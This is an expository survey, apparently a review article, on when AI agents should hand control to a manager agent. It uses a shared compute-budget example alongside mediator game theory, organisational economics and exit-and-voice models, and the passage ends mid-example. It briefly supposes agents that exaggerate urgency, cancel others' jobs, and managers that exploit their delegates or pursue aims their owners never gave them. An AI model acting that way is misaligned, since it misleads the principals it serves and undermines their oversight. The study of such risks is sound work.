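# Delegating Control to an Autonomous Manager in Multi-Agent AI Systems

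## What it means to put one agent in charge of others

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in a loop: it plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, treats the loop as the defining feature, so a language model that answers one question and stops does not count. Organisations already use agents built on large language models to write code, answer customers and process documents. When several agents share a budget, calendar or code repository, what one does limits what the others can do. The agents can settle this among themselves, or one of them, the *manager*, can have authority to decide for the others, direct them, or reward and punish them. *Delegation of control* means giving the manager a decision that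 an agent could have made itself, for a set time or until that agent withdraws.

### A night's compute budget

One experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses an ordinary case in which four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, share a computing cluster, and each has an agent to manage that night's jobs. The jobs need 288 million output tokens, but the cluster can use only 100 million before 9 a.m. (Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure language-model use.)

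The researchers want different things. Nadia needs 72 million tokens for 40 test runs, which supply the evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor needs 54 million for ten experiments for the final version of a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar needs 72 million for 40 routine checks, but he tells his agent to drop as many as it has to. Rosa needs 90 million for a two-stage build whose second stage cannot start until the first has finished, and she says Friday would be fine. The agents therefore have *differing interests*, meaning that each is instructed to bring about a different outcome, whether or not software can want anything.

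The night's work can fail even if no agent uses more than it planned to. All 92 jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes. At their planned speed they use a total of 320,000 tokens a minute, so if every agent lets its own jobs run, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Each job needs about fifteen hours, so Nadia's tests, Viktor's experiments and Omar's checks would all be about a third done, with none complete. Restraint by a single agent would not help much. If Omar's agent cancelled all 40 checks at the start, the other three agents would still need 216 million tokens and would run out after about seven hours.

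An agent can act selfishly by putting more workers on its own jobs to try to finish them before the budget runs out. This helps the agent as long as the others don't do the same. If they do, total demand passes the cluster's limit of 400,000 tokens a minute, and the scheduler starts interrupting work in progress, throwing away partial output and billing for it a second time. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. The compute night fits this pattern only loosely, because Omar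 and Rosa have already said that they can give way.

A decent plan is to run Nadia's 40 tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which together use 99 million tokens. To reach a similar plan on their own, the agents need to make a *collective decision*, which means choosing by negotiation, voting or mutual adjustment with no one in charge. In one version of the experiment they can message each other to do this, but the process can fail in several ways. The jobs keep running while the agents talk, so an hour of discussion uses about 12.6 million tokens on jobs the plan would cancel, and the plan then no longer fits the budget. Each agent may wait for another to cut first. An agent may also overstate how urgent its jobs are, which Reid and colleagues list among the risks whenever agents compete for a shared resource. The cluster does not check ownership, so any agent can cancel anyone's jobs.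 The log records who cancelled a job, but the lost progress cannot be recovered.

To have one agent decide, Paliskara and colleagues put all four requests into a single message to it, ending with the instruction to do its best for everyone. A *coordinator* is an agent that serves every user at once, in place of a separate agent for each. It can compare Nadia's deadline with Rosa's using only the users' own accounts, and it can start cancelling in the first minute. Less visibly, the users give up having agents of their own. If Rosa's experiment becomes urgent at ten in the evening, she has to persuade an agent that also works for three other people.

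### Four questions to ask about a manager

**Does it have interests of its own?** Imagine that Nadia's agent runs the cluster for everybody. It has the same tools and information as the coordinator, and it may well choose the same plan, since Nadia's tests are probably the most urgent work. But Viktor cannot tell from the result whether the agent used its judgement or favoured Nadia. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) study this kind of manager in *The Delegation Dilemma*. They group agents into *constituencies*, each made up of one manager and the agents that have delegated to it. The manager can take a private gain at a delegate's expense, which they call *exploitation*. In their model, this can represent outright appropriation or something as mild as preferential allocation. Each delegate also suffers a separate loss from giving up direct control, even when the manager behaves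 perfectly well.

At the other end is the *mediator*, which has no interests of its own, follows a published rule and acts only for the agents that chose to delegate to it. For the compute night, the rule might be to run Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments if all four agents delegate, and to run the delegators' jobs as fast as possible if anyone stays out. The second part of the rule gives each agent a reason to delegate.

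A manager can have no interests of its own and still not be neutral. Paliskara and colleagues also tried a *team lead*, an added agent that directs or advises the others while each user keeps an agent of their own. They instructed it to spend each token where it would achieve most, even if the four teams ended up with very unequal shares. That standard is defensible, but Omar did not pick it. *Agency loss* is the shortfall between what a delegating party would have wanted and what its delegate brings about, and it can come from a mistaken estimate or somebody else's standard as easily as from self-dealing. *Responsiveness* is how far the manager's decisions follow the interests of those who delegated. Much of the research studies managers built without interests, and the findings do not necessarily apply to managers that have them.

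**Does the manager command, advise, or pay and punish?** The team lead comes in two forms. In one, only the lead has tools that can change a job, and the researchers' agents can only view the dashboard and send messages. In the other, the lead advises, and the agents are instructed to follow its decisions but keep their tools. A third kind of manager leaves every agent in control of its own jobs and uses financial incentives, such as charging more for tokens at busy hours or fining an agent that cancels another's work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such incentives "top down" when a system designer sets them for a whole population. Agents can also pay each other without a manager. For example, Nadia's agent might pay Rosa's to wait until Friday. Tewolde and colleagues test this sort of contract between players alongside mediators.

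**Did the agents choose it?** Agents may be able to choose which manager to have and whether to delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues leave both choices to the agents. Each agent proposes a mediator, all of them vote on the proposals, and then each decides for itself whether to delegate to the winner. The team lead on the compute cluster is instead imposed on the agents, who each get a note saying that it is in charge tonight. A manager that needs agents to sign up has to look better to each of them than acting alone. An imposed manager can immediately make some agents worse off, which may still be right for the group, as when Omar's checks get nothing.

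**Can they leave, and how soon?** *Exit* means withdrawing delegation, either to act alone or to join another manager (*switching*). The alternative is *voice*, which means staying and trying to change the manager's conduct by complaint, vote or bargaining. The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Voice can be more limited than it looks. In one variant of the compute experiment, agents are instructed to report their jobs' numbers promptly and accurately, follow the allocation, and come back only with new facts. Omar's agent may therefore correct the lead's arithmetic but not argue for a larger share.

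*Lock-in* is the time or cost involved in leaving once an agent wants to. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write it into the rules by making delegation binding for a number of rounds. It can also come from the task, since a right to leave at once is worth little if everything that matters happens in the first half hour. Suppose Omar's agent can withdraw whenever it likes, and does so at midnight after finding that the manager has cancelled all its checks. It gets its tools back, but a check takes fifteen hours at the planned speed, only nine hours are left, and other jobs have used much of the budget.

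The managers in these studies answer the four questions quite differently:

| Manager | Own interests | Power | How it gets the job | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator (Paliskara and colleagues) | None | Decides everything | Experimenters install it | None; users have no agent of their own |
| Team lead with sole control (same study) | None | Commands | Experimenters install it | None before morning |
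| Advisory team lead (same study) | None | Advises | Experimenters install it | Agents keep their tools and could ignore it, against instructions |
| Mediator (Tewolde and colleagues) | None | Acts for agents that delegate | Agents propose and vote | An agent can stay out, but not withdraw after delegating |
| Self-interested manager (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues) | Yes | Decides for delegates and can exploit them | Agents volunteer; others choose whether to join | At the end of a fixed term |

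### One owner or many

Paliskara and colleagues also wrote a version of the night in which one researcher, Maya, owns all 92 jobs. The shortage is just as bad, and something still has to be given up. But every trade-off is now between two things Maya wants, and she can say which she wants more.

Suppose that Maya used four agents for the work and told all of them to get the most out of the whole set. They could still fail, by cancelling the same job twice or by each assuming that another had made the cuts. Hammond and colleagues call failure among agents with the same goal *miscoordination*, and failure among agents with different goals *conflict*. Agents share a goal in this sense only if they prefer the same outcomes, so two agents that each want to win the same prize do not share one. When agents do share a goal, appointing a manager is easy, at least in principle. One agent announces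 what it will do and the rest follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

With four researchers, both parts of that argument can fail. Omar's agent may have a reason to exaggerate, Rosa's may have a reason to restart a job that the manager has cancelled, and a manager that belongs to Nadia may have a reason to slant its announcement in her favour. This is why conflicts of interest matter mainly when agents answer to different *principals*, the people or groups on whose behalf they act. When all the agents share one principal, the manager can still be slow or mistaken, but it has no one else's interests to favour unless it has acquired aims that its owner never gave it.

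Ownership is only a rough guide to this. The four researchers share one organisation's cluster but want different things from it. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, but that agents working for different members of staff could come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. Careless instructions can also cause conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use, in which three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. No manager could have satisfied all three. An owner who noticed the conflict could have ended it by correcting two of the instructions, but this would not be possible if the instructions came from three separate customers.

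The number of owners also affects who can appoint a manager. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can install or remove a manager at any time. Where several organisations work under common rules, the manager's powers have to come from their agreement or from whoever runs the platform. In an open environment, no central authority exists to impose a manager, so a manager can manage only the agents that choose to join it.

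### Three questions, and the evidence for them

When do agents do better by handing control to a manager than by deciding together? How should designers set the manager's authority and monitor its use? Does the agents' ability to leave or switch managers keep a manager responsive, or does it come too late to matter?

Formal models can show which conditions would make delegation work and the direction of each condition's effect, but not whether real agents meet those conditions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call their model "deliberately stylized" and present its main theorem as a statement of what is feasible, not a forecast. Experiments can change only the manager while holding the tasks and agents fixed, but they show only what happens with the participants, instructions and scenarios tested. Field reports show what happens when the jobs and money are real, but they seldom include the same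 system running without its manager, so they leave open how much the manager affected the outcome.

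## Models of when a manager does better than a collective decision

### A neutral manager in the prisoner's dilemma

Economists and game theorists studied delegation long before language models existed, and their clearest results concern the mediator, which has no stake in the outcome. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator follows a list of instructions, published before anyone acts, with one entry for each group of players that might delegate. Two players need three entries, and the four agents on the compute cluster would need fifteen. The mediator finds out who has delegated and carries out the matching entry. It has no power over anyone else, so a player that doesn't delegate keeps all its original options. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, make this limit part of the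 definition.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section and give each player the option of delegating. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on its behalf. One player's points are then:

| The player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

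If the other player cooperates, delegating and defecting both get 3, because the mediator defects when it has only one client. If the other player defects, both choices get 1. If the other player delegates, delegating gets 2 but defecting gets 1, because the mediator then defects too. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. It beats cooperating directly whatever the other player does. Each player can therefore see that delegating is safe without trusting the other or guessing what the other will do, though both have to trust the mediator.

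The rule works because the mediator defects for a lone delegator, which is that player's best move anyway. If the mediator instead cooperated for everyone who delegated, a delegator facing a defector would get 0, and a player who expected the other to delegate could defect and collect 3, so delegating would be a mistake.

Other threats are more expensive. Ashlagi and colleagues study mediators that bid for advertisers in auctions for slots on search pages. To punish an advertiser who stayed out, such a mediator could bid very high for the ones who joined, but those clients would have to pay the bids. Ashlagi and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they look only for mediators under which a client who reports truthfully never takes a loss, whatever the others do.

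### The general result and its limits

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the same device works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only one is mutual defection. In any game where the players choose once and simultaneously, a mediator can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a given Nash equilibrium, even when the players themselves have to propose the mediator and vote for it.

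To prove this, call the poor equilibrium *s* and the better outcome *a*. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays *a* for all of them. If anyone stays out, it plays each delegator's part in *s*. Suppose all the players but one have delegated. If the last player stays out, its opponents play *s*, so by the definition of an equilibrium it can get no more than *s* would give it. If it delegates, it gets *a*, which it prefers.

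With the vote added, each player proposes this mediator, approves no other, and plays its part in *s* if another mediator wins. A player who got a different mediator elected would be the only one using it, against opponents playing *s*, and so would gain nothing.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium. If nobody else delegates, the mediator has one client, and its best move for that client against defectors is to defect. The client gets 1, the same as it would have got alone, so no player has a reason to delegate first. In the two-player game this equilibrium is fragile, at least if the players have adopted the right rule, because even a 1% chance that the other player will delegate then makes delegating strictly better.

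With more players, it becomes harder to get everyone to delegate, and one agent that doesn't sends everyone back to *s*. If each agent independently delegates with 90% probability, four agents all delegate about 66% of the time, and twenty agents only 12% of the time. Letting the mediator cooperate without full delegation can make matters worse by rewarding agents that stay out. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none does. If the mediator contributed for two delegators while the third player kept its money, those two would get 1 each and the third would get 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by delegating too.

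The mediator could do better here with more information. Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator knows who has delegated but doesn't see what the other players do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) lets the mediator see those players' actions before it moves. In the public goods game, it could then contribute for its two clients if the third player contributed independently, and hold back otherwise. An agent whose owner forbids delegation could still take part. Seeing the other players' actions first is plausible on a compute cluster that logs every change, but much less so in a sealed-bid auction.

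The theorem covers only outcomes that everyone prefers, which may not include the best one for the group. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the group's best outcome is always one that everyone prefers in symmetric games, where players could swap places without changing the game. If that outcome is unequal, the mediator can draw lots for the better position.

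When players' positions differ, a mediator may be unable to achieve the highest total payoff. In an example from *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), two companies each choose an AI agent, with either a strong model or a cheap one, to bargain over a contract. The second company can also add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. The total is highest, at 8.47, when both use the cheap model without the tool, but then the first company gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The second company can secure 3.90 whatever the first does, so no mediator could get it to delegate to that plan.

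Strong models without the tool would give the companies 3.91 and 4.23. Both prefer this to 3.90, and a mediator could deliver it, although the total is only 8.14 rather than the full 8.47. Drawing lots between the two plans would recover most of the difference. A platform that banned the tool would achieve the full total, but the second company would be 0.05 worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the ban as an example of a useful intervention. They also discuss the complaint that intervention can leave one party worse off to raise the total, and suggest requiring that nobody loses as one remedy. In this example, that requirement would rule out their ban.

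### When advice or a payment is enough

A mediator acts for its clients, so they must give it a lot of power. A manager that only recommends actions needs less power, and it can be enough when agents just need to choose matching actions. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting remains each agent's best choice whatever the manager recommends.

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two companies whose agents have to negotiate in either free text or a structured format. If both use free text, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. In one equilibrium, both companies randomise, mismatch slightly more than half of the time, and average a combined payoff of less than 2 out of a possible 8. A manager that tosses a coin to choose the format and tells both companies the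 result gives each an average of 4. Neither company has a reason to ignore the coin, since it knows the other will follow it.

A promise of payment also works. Suppose the manager offers the first company a bonus worth 6 if it uses free text while the other uses the structured format. Free text is then the first company's better choice whatever the second company does. The second company can see this, so it uses free text too, and the manager never has to pay. But everyone must believe that the manager would pay, and Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could make or enforce payments. The manager also has to choose which company to favour, because this promise leads to the outcome that favours the first.

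### Teams, monitors and outside budget holders

The models so far give the manager no interests of its own. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. They assume that a mediator wants to maximise its own profit, but they leave that goal out of the model and assume it is closely aligned with serving clients well. Research on firms instead assumes that whoever is in charge will pursue their own interests.

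Suppose four companies share a code base, and each has an agent reviewing it. A careful review costs the agent's owner 3 in computing and adds 8 to the value of the code, which the four owners share equally. An owner therefore pays 3 and gets back only 2, so it does better by having its agent skim. Yet each owner ends up with 5 if all four agents are careful, and with nothing if all four skim.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), argued that team members have an incentive to shirk when the joint result doesn't reveal who contributed what. Their remedy is a specialist monitor that observes the work itself, sets each member's pay and can replace members. To discourage the monitor from shirking too, they proposed letting it keep whatever remains after it has paid everyone else.

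If the monitor pays 4 for each careful review and spends 4 on checking, it keeps 12 of the 32. If it stops checking and one agent skims at full pay, the monitor loses 8, so it has good reason to check.

This only partly answers the question. The monitor also has a reason to accuse agents falsely, since every fee it withholds adds 4 to its own share. And the owners now earn 1 each instead of the 5 they could have had. They would still accept, because they would otherwise get nothing, but the monitor takes most of the gain from cooperation. Competition from other monitors might limit how much it takes if the owners could switch.

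Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team can do without the checking if someone outside it can withhold money. He proved that when members always divide the whole output among themselves, no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. In the code review example, four careful reviews give the owners 32, or 20 after their costs. If one agent skims, the code is worth 24, and the owners divide all of it without knowing who was at fault. To deter every owner from skimming, each one's share of the 24 would have to be no more than its part of the 20, which is impossible because the shares add up to 24.

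An outside budget holder can break the deadlock by paying each owner 8 if the code reaches its full value of 32 and nothing otherwise. If the other three agents are careful, an owner now nets 5 if its own agent is careful and nothing if it skims. As with the mediator, all four agents skimming is still an equilibrium, because an owner whose agent is the only careful one loses 3.

The budget holder has a worse conflict of interest than the monitor. It keeps nothing if the reviews go well and 24 if a single agent skims. It could secretly pay one owner 6 to skim, more than the 5 the owner gets for doing the job properly, and keep the other 18. The arrangement needs a budget holder that has no use for the money, or someone else to watch the budget holder.

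### Bias and local knowledge

Even a well-meaning manager may know too little. Holmström's work from the late 1970s and early 1980s also introduced the *delegation problem*, which is how much freedom to give an informed party when the party with authority doesn't know the right answer, the informed party has somewhat different aims, and neither can pay the other.

In a simple example, a manager allocates machine time to an agent's job. The best allocation for the group is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 hours. The agent knows the figure but always wants 2 hours more. The loss is the square of the error, so an error of 3 hours gives a loss of 9. A manager that doesn't ask the agent will choose 6 hours, and its average loss will be 12. If the agent decides for itself, it always takes 2 hours too many, and the loss is 4.

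The manager could also decide after listening to the agent. It can't trust an exact number, because the agent would add 2 hours to what its job needs. If the manager subtracted 2 to correct for this, the agent would add 4, and so on. The manager can believe only a much vaguer message. If the agent reports "two hours or less", the manager grants 1, and if it reports "more than two", the manager grants 7. An agent whose job needs exactly 2 hours wants 4, which is midway between 1 and 7, so it has no reason to misreport, and neither does any other agent. The average loss is 7.

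Holmström's solution was to let the informed party choose within limits. With the best cap, 10 hours here, the loss falls to about 3.1. The next table adds an agent that wants 5 hours too many, for which the best cap is 7 hours.

| Who decides | Average loss if the agent wants 2 hours extra | Average loss if it wants 5 hours extra |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, without asking | 12 | 12 |
| Manager, after the agent's report | 7 | 12 |
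| Agent, freely | 4 | 25 |
| Agent, up to a cap | 3.1 | 11.1 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared handing a decision to the informed party with listening to that party and then deciding. He found that handing over the decision is better as long as the informed party's bias is small relative to the uncertainty. When the bias is large, the manager should keep the decision, although it then learns nothing from the informed party's reports.

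A manager's own bias adds to the loss from its ignorance. If it leans 2 hours towards generosity, it picks 8 instead of 6 and loses 16. But a biased manager can be worth having if it knows enough that the agent doesn't, for example because it can see the load on the whole cluster. An agent that has to guess loses 12 by deciding for itself and only 4 by handing over to an informed manager with the same 2-hour bias.

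### Why coordination does not always require a centre

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) extends this to two linked decisions. Two divisions of a company each make a decision, such as how to design a product for their region. Each design should suit local conditions, which only that division's head knows, but similar designs are cheaper to produce. The heads favour their own division's profit. Headquarters wants the highest total profit, so it's an unbiased manager. The heads can either report their local conditions to headquarters, which then makes both decisions, or talk to each other and decide separately.

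Alonso and colleagues found that even when matching matters a great deal, headquarters often doesn't do better than the heads would on their own, because it learns less from their reports. The heads expect headquarters to impose a compromise that takes little account of local conditions, so each exaggerates to pull the compromise its way.

Without headquarters, exaggeration tends to backfire. A head who convinces the other to expect an extreme design may find that the other has moved too far towards it, leaving a costly mismatch. The more matching matters, the more carefully the two heads listen to each other and the less they exaggerate.

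Headquarters still gets more accurate reports than the division heads give each other, but this advantage shrinks towards zero as coordination becomes more important. Each head, however, knows their own division's conditions exactly. If the divisions are alike and decide simultaneously, and the heads' interests are close enough, separate decisions always do better than central ones. This also holds when the divisions differ moderately in size.

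Alonso and colleagues give General Motors as an example. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's head kept full control of that division.

The company could also put one division in charge of the other, much as Nadia's agent might run the cluster for everybody. According to Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein's own summary of the paper (2008), this is the best arrangement when that division has more private information than the other and a small bias, and the need for coordination is large.

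All of this depends on headquarters being unable to commit in advance to a rule for using the reports. If it could, central control would never do worse, since headquarters could promise to do whatever the divisions would have done. A mediator is committed to its rule by definition, which largely explains why mediator theory is so much more favorable to managers. An AI manager could resemble either. One that runs published code, which the agents can inspect and nobody can change quickly, resembles a mediator. A language model that reads everyone's messages and uses its judgement is closer to headquarters, and agents have the same reason as the divisions to exaggerate to it.

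A binding rule doesn't guarantee honest reports either. Ashlagi and colleagues extend mediators to games where players have private information and report it when they delegate. In their introductory example, the informed player receives a payoff of 2 whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by being honest. Omar's agent would have a reason to exaggerate its urgency if claiming more urgency got it more tokens.

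### The cost of reaching agreement

Most of these models treat decisions as instantaneous. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's study of how groups choose their voting rules, focuses on the cost of deciding. It compares how two costs change as more people have to agree. The cost of being overruled falls, reaching zero at unanimity, when anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. The cost of reaching agreement rises, steeply near unanimity because the last few people can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. With a single decider, the cost of reaching agreement is lowest and the cost of being overruled is highest.

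On the compute night, an hour of discussion would leave about 87 million tokens for the agreed plan, enough for Nadia's 40 tests and two of Viktor's experiments instead of five. A manager that decides in the first minute can therefore make a mistake that loses roughly three experiments and still match four agents that take an hour to find the perfect plan. If the agents could agree in five minutes, the manager would have far less room for error.

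Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on wide agreement where a bad decision could hurt them badly, and to accept a single decider for frequent, minor choices. This suggests letting a manager handle the routine allocation of jobs while the agents keep a vote on matters such as whether anyone may delete another's work.

Agents that use a mediator still have to agree on its rule. Tewolde and colleagues have agents vote by marking every proposal they find acceptable, with ties broken at random. They considered letting each agent choose freely among all the proposed mediators, but agents might then have delegated to different ones, which would have created a new coordination problem. Once agents agree on a rule, they can use it many times, which saves them the effort of negotiating each time.

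### Conditions and assumptions

In these models, a manager helps only if the agents would otherwise do badly because of conflicting incentives, poor information or slow bargaining. Madmon and Tennenholtz, who argue for wider use of mediators, accept that intervention can do more harm than good, and they call for ways to detect the situations that need it. To resolve a conflict of incentives, the manager also needs a credible response to agents that don't cooperate, such as defecting on behalf of an agent that is the only one to delegate, or withholding a team's pay. When the manager has interests of its own, its bias must harm the agents less than the ignorance, shirking or delay that the manager removes. When the important knowledge is local and the agents want similar things, they may do better to make their own decisions and talk to each other, even if coordination is vital.

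These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that players know what each outcome is worth to them and choose the best reply, and that the mediator carries out its rule without error or tampering. Tewolde and colleagues found, however, that some language models don't delegate when doing so would benefit them. The CoopEval theorem also covers only deviations by one player at a time. Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on the stricter requirement that no group of players can gain by deviating together, which matters if some agents share an owner or can make private deals.

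The compute night violates a more basic assumption, that everyone strictly prefers the new outcome. None of Omar's checks finish, with or without the plan that favours Nadia and Viktor. His agent neither gains nor loses by delegating, so the theorem gives it no reason to join. The other owners would have to offer Omar something, such as priority on another night, or someone with authority over the cluster would have to impose the plan.

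## Models of how the threat of exit restrains a manager

### Leaving and complaining

A mediator's clients don't have to worry that it will turn against them, because it carries out a published rule, but a manager with its own interests needs a reason to treat its delegates well. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described exit and voice as two checks on an organisation whose performance slips. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice, and Hirschman wanted each group to take the other's subject seriously.

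A manager that loses a delegate learns that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. A delegate that complains can name the fault, but complaining takes effort and the manager can ignore it. Hirschman also worried that easy exit weakens voice, his term for complaint. If a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality may be the first to pay for a private one, and they would also have complained most effectively. School officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. On the compute cluster, suppose Rosa's agent is the only one that checks the manager's arithmetic. If it moves to another cluster after the manager's first mistake, the remaining agents won't catch later ones.

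Hirschman thought the worst cases lay between monopoly and free competition, where enough people can leave to weaken the complaints but too few leave to hurt the organisation. He also noticed that a choice of suppliers may not help if they are all equally bad. Each then loses its unhappy customers to the others and gains theirs, so no supplier's sales fall.

### Competition for residents

The classic optimistic account of exit is Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which residents choose among communities with different taxes and public services. They show what they want by moving, or "voting with their feet", as CSISS's *Charles M. Tiebout*, a short guide to the paper from an American social science centre, puts it. People who want good services and will pay high taxes end up together, and in equilibrium nobody can gain by moving again. Managers of AI agents could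 compete in the same way, with one offering fast results for a high fee and another offering cheap overnight work.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that there are many towns, that residents know what each one offers, and that they can move freely because they live on dividends and aren't tied to a job. Software may be able to move more easily than people, but the agents on the compute night have only one cluster. Tiebout also treated each town's taxes and services as more or less fixed, so his theory explains how residents find a town that suits them, but not what stops the town from raising their taxes once they settle there.

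### Who can make a ruler listen

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models a government that has deliberately taken something from a citizen. She can leave, accept the loss, or complain, which itself lowers her payoff. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

The same game applies to a manager that takes machine time worth 1 from a delegate. Suppose the delegate loses 0.3 by complaining, gets 0.2 by leaving, and gets 0 by staying without the machine time. Suppose also that the manager values keeping the delegate at 3. If the manager ignores a complaint, the delegate will leave, since 0.2 is more than 0, and the manager will have only the 1 it took. The manager does better by returning the time and keeping the delegate, so it will do that. The delegate can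 foresee this, so it complains and ends up with 0.7.

The outcome depends on both sides' positions. If leaving would make the delegate 0.2 worse off, it will stay however badly the manager treats it. The manager can then ignore it, and the delegate has no reason to complain, which would lower its payoff by 0.3. If the manager values the delegate at only 0.5, it would rather keep the machine time and let the delegate go. Clark and colleagues conclude that a government responds only to citizens who can credibly leave and whose loyalty it values more than what it took from them.

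An exit option can also be so good that the delegate leaves without complaining. If leaving were worth 0.8, the delegate would do this even though the manager would have given in to a complaint. This resembles Hirschman's school example, in which wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform send their children elsewhere, an outcome Clark and colleagues call tragic.

In a second version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it depends on a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave, it takes nothing from her because it can foresee her response. The most influential citizens may therefore never complain or leave. Citizens with no influence are also silent, because complaining would be wasted effort. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose government looked stable and independent of its citizens until Hungary opened its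 border with Austria in May 1989. Once East Germans could leave, they also began to protest, and the government turned out to need them. Someone monitoring an AI manager can therefore treat a low number of complaints and departures as a good sign only if the agents could have left.

Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) treats voice more like bargaining. Exit causes losses, which an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a better policy. Voice gives members a share of the total benefit of avoiding those losses. Here too, members who could never leave have nothing to bargain with.

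*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on how political scientists have used Hirschman's ideas, objects that such models skip the hardest part of politics, which is getting people to act together. Clark and colleagues explicitly set that problem aside. People may organise because they can't escape individually. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can stop buying it, and protest may be the only remedy. On this view, citizens have influence when exit is easy or nearly impossible, and are weakest in between.

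How far this applies to AI agents depends on what they can withhold. If the manager needs the agents to run the jobs, they could jointly refuse to work. But when a team lead has sole control of the cluster's tools, as in one of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, the jobs will still run even if the other agents all complain.

### Why a larger group protects each member less

Clark and colleagues take the value of keeping a citizen as given. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues derive it from the size of the group, and find that a larger group is more attractive to join but gives each member less protection.

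Running a constituency costs something each round, for example for shared infrastructure or administration. If the total cost for *m* members, including the manager, is K(m), each pays an equal share c(m) = K(m)/m, and an agent on its own pays c(1). A delegate also loses ℓ each round from giving up direct control. Its net saving from delegating to a well-behaved manager is:

c(1) − c(m) − ℓ

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues assume that c(m) doesn't rise as members join. The saving therefore grows with the size of the group, so if delegation is ever worthwhile, it becomes so at some minimum size.

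The manager benefits from members too, because they share its costs. If one leaves, the manager's own share rises by:

D(m) = c(m−1) − c(m)

Keeping one member is worth D(m) to the manager each round. In the simplest case, the total cost is a fixed amount κ, so c(m) = κ/m and D(m) = κ/(m(m−1)). If κ is 1, a second member cuts the manager's cost from 1 to 0.5, while a thirtieth cuts it from about 0.034 to 0.033. Agents deciding whether to join consider the whole saving, which all the other members help to produce, but a manager deciding whether to cheat one delegate considers only that delegate's contribution, which is tiny in a large group.

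Suppose the manager can take *d* from one delegate in every round. Delegation is binding for a term of L rounds. After each round the whole interaction continues with probability δ, which means that a payoff two rounds away counts for only δ² of its value. The manager's expected gain from exploiting the delegate for the full term is:

d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

When the term ends, there is a probability α that the delegate has detected the exploitation and leaves. The manager then pays an extra D(m) in every later round, so its expected loss is:

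αδ^L·D(m)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = αδ^L·D(m)/(1 − δ)

The manager has no reason to exploit the delegate if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling the 1 − δ on both sides leaves the condition:

αδ^L·D(m) ≥ d(1 − δ^L)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a constituency *accountable* if it meets this condition. They assume that D(m) falls or stays constant as the group grows. The left side then shrinks with group size while the right side stays the same, so there is usually a maximum size at which a group is accountable.

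### A worked example with 30 agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5, with α = 1, so exploited delegates always find out and leave. Exploiting one delegate for a five-round term then brings the manager about 1.96 in total, whatever the size of the group. The expected loss depends heavily on size:

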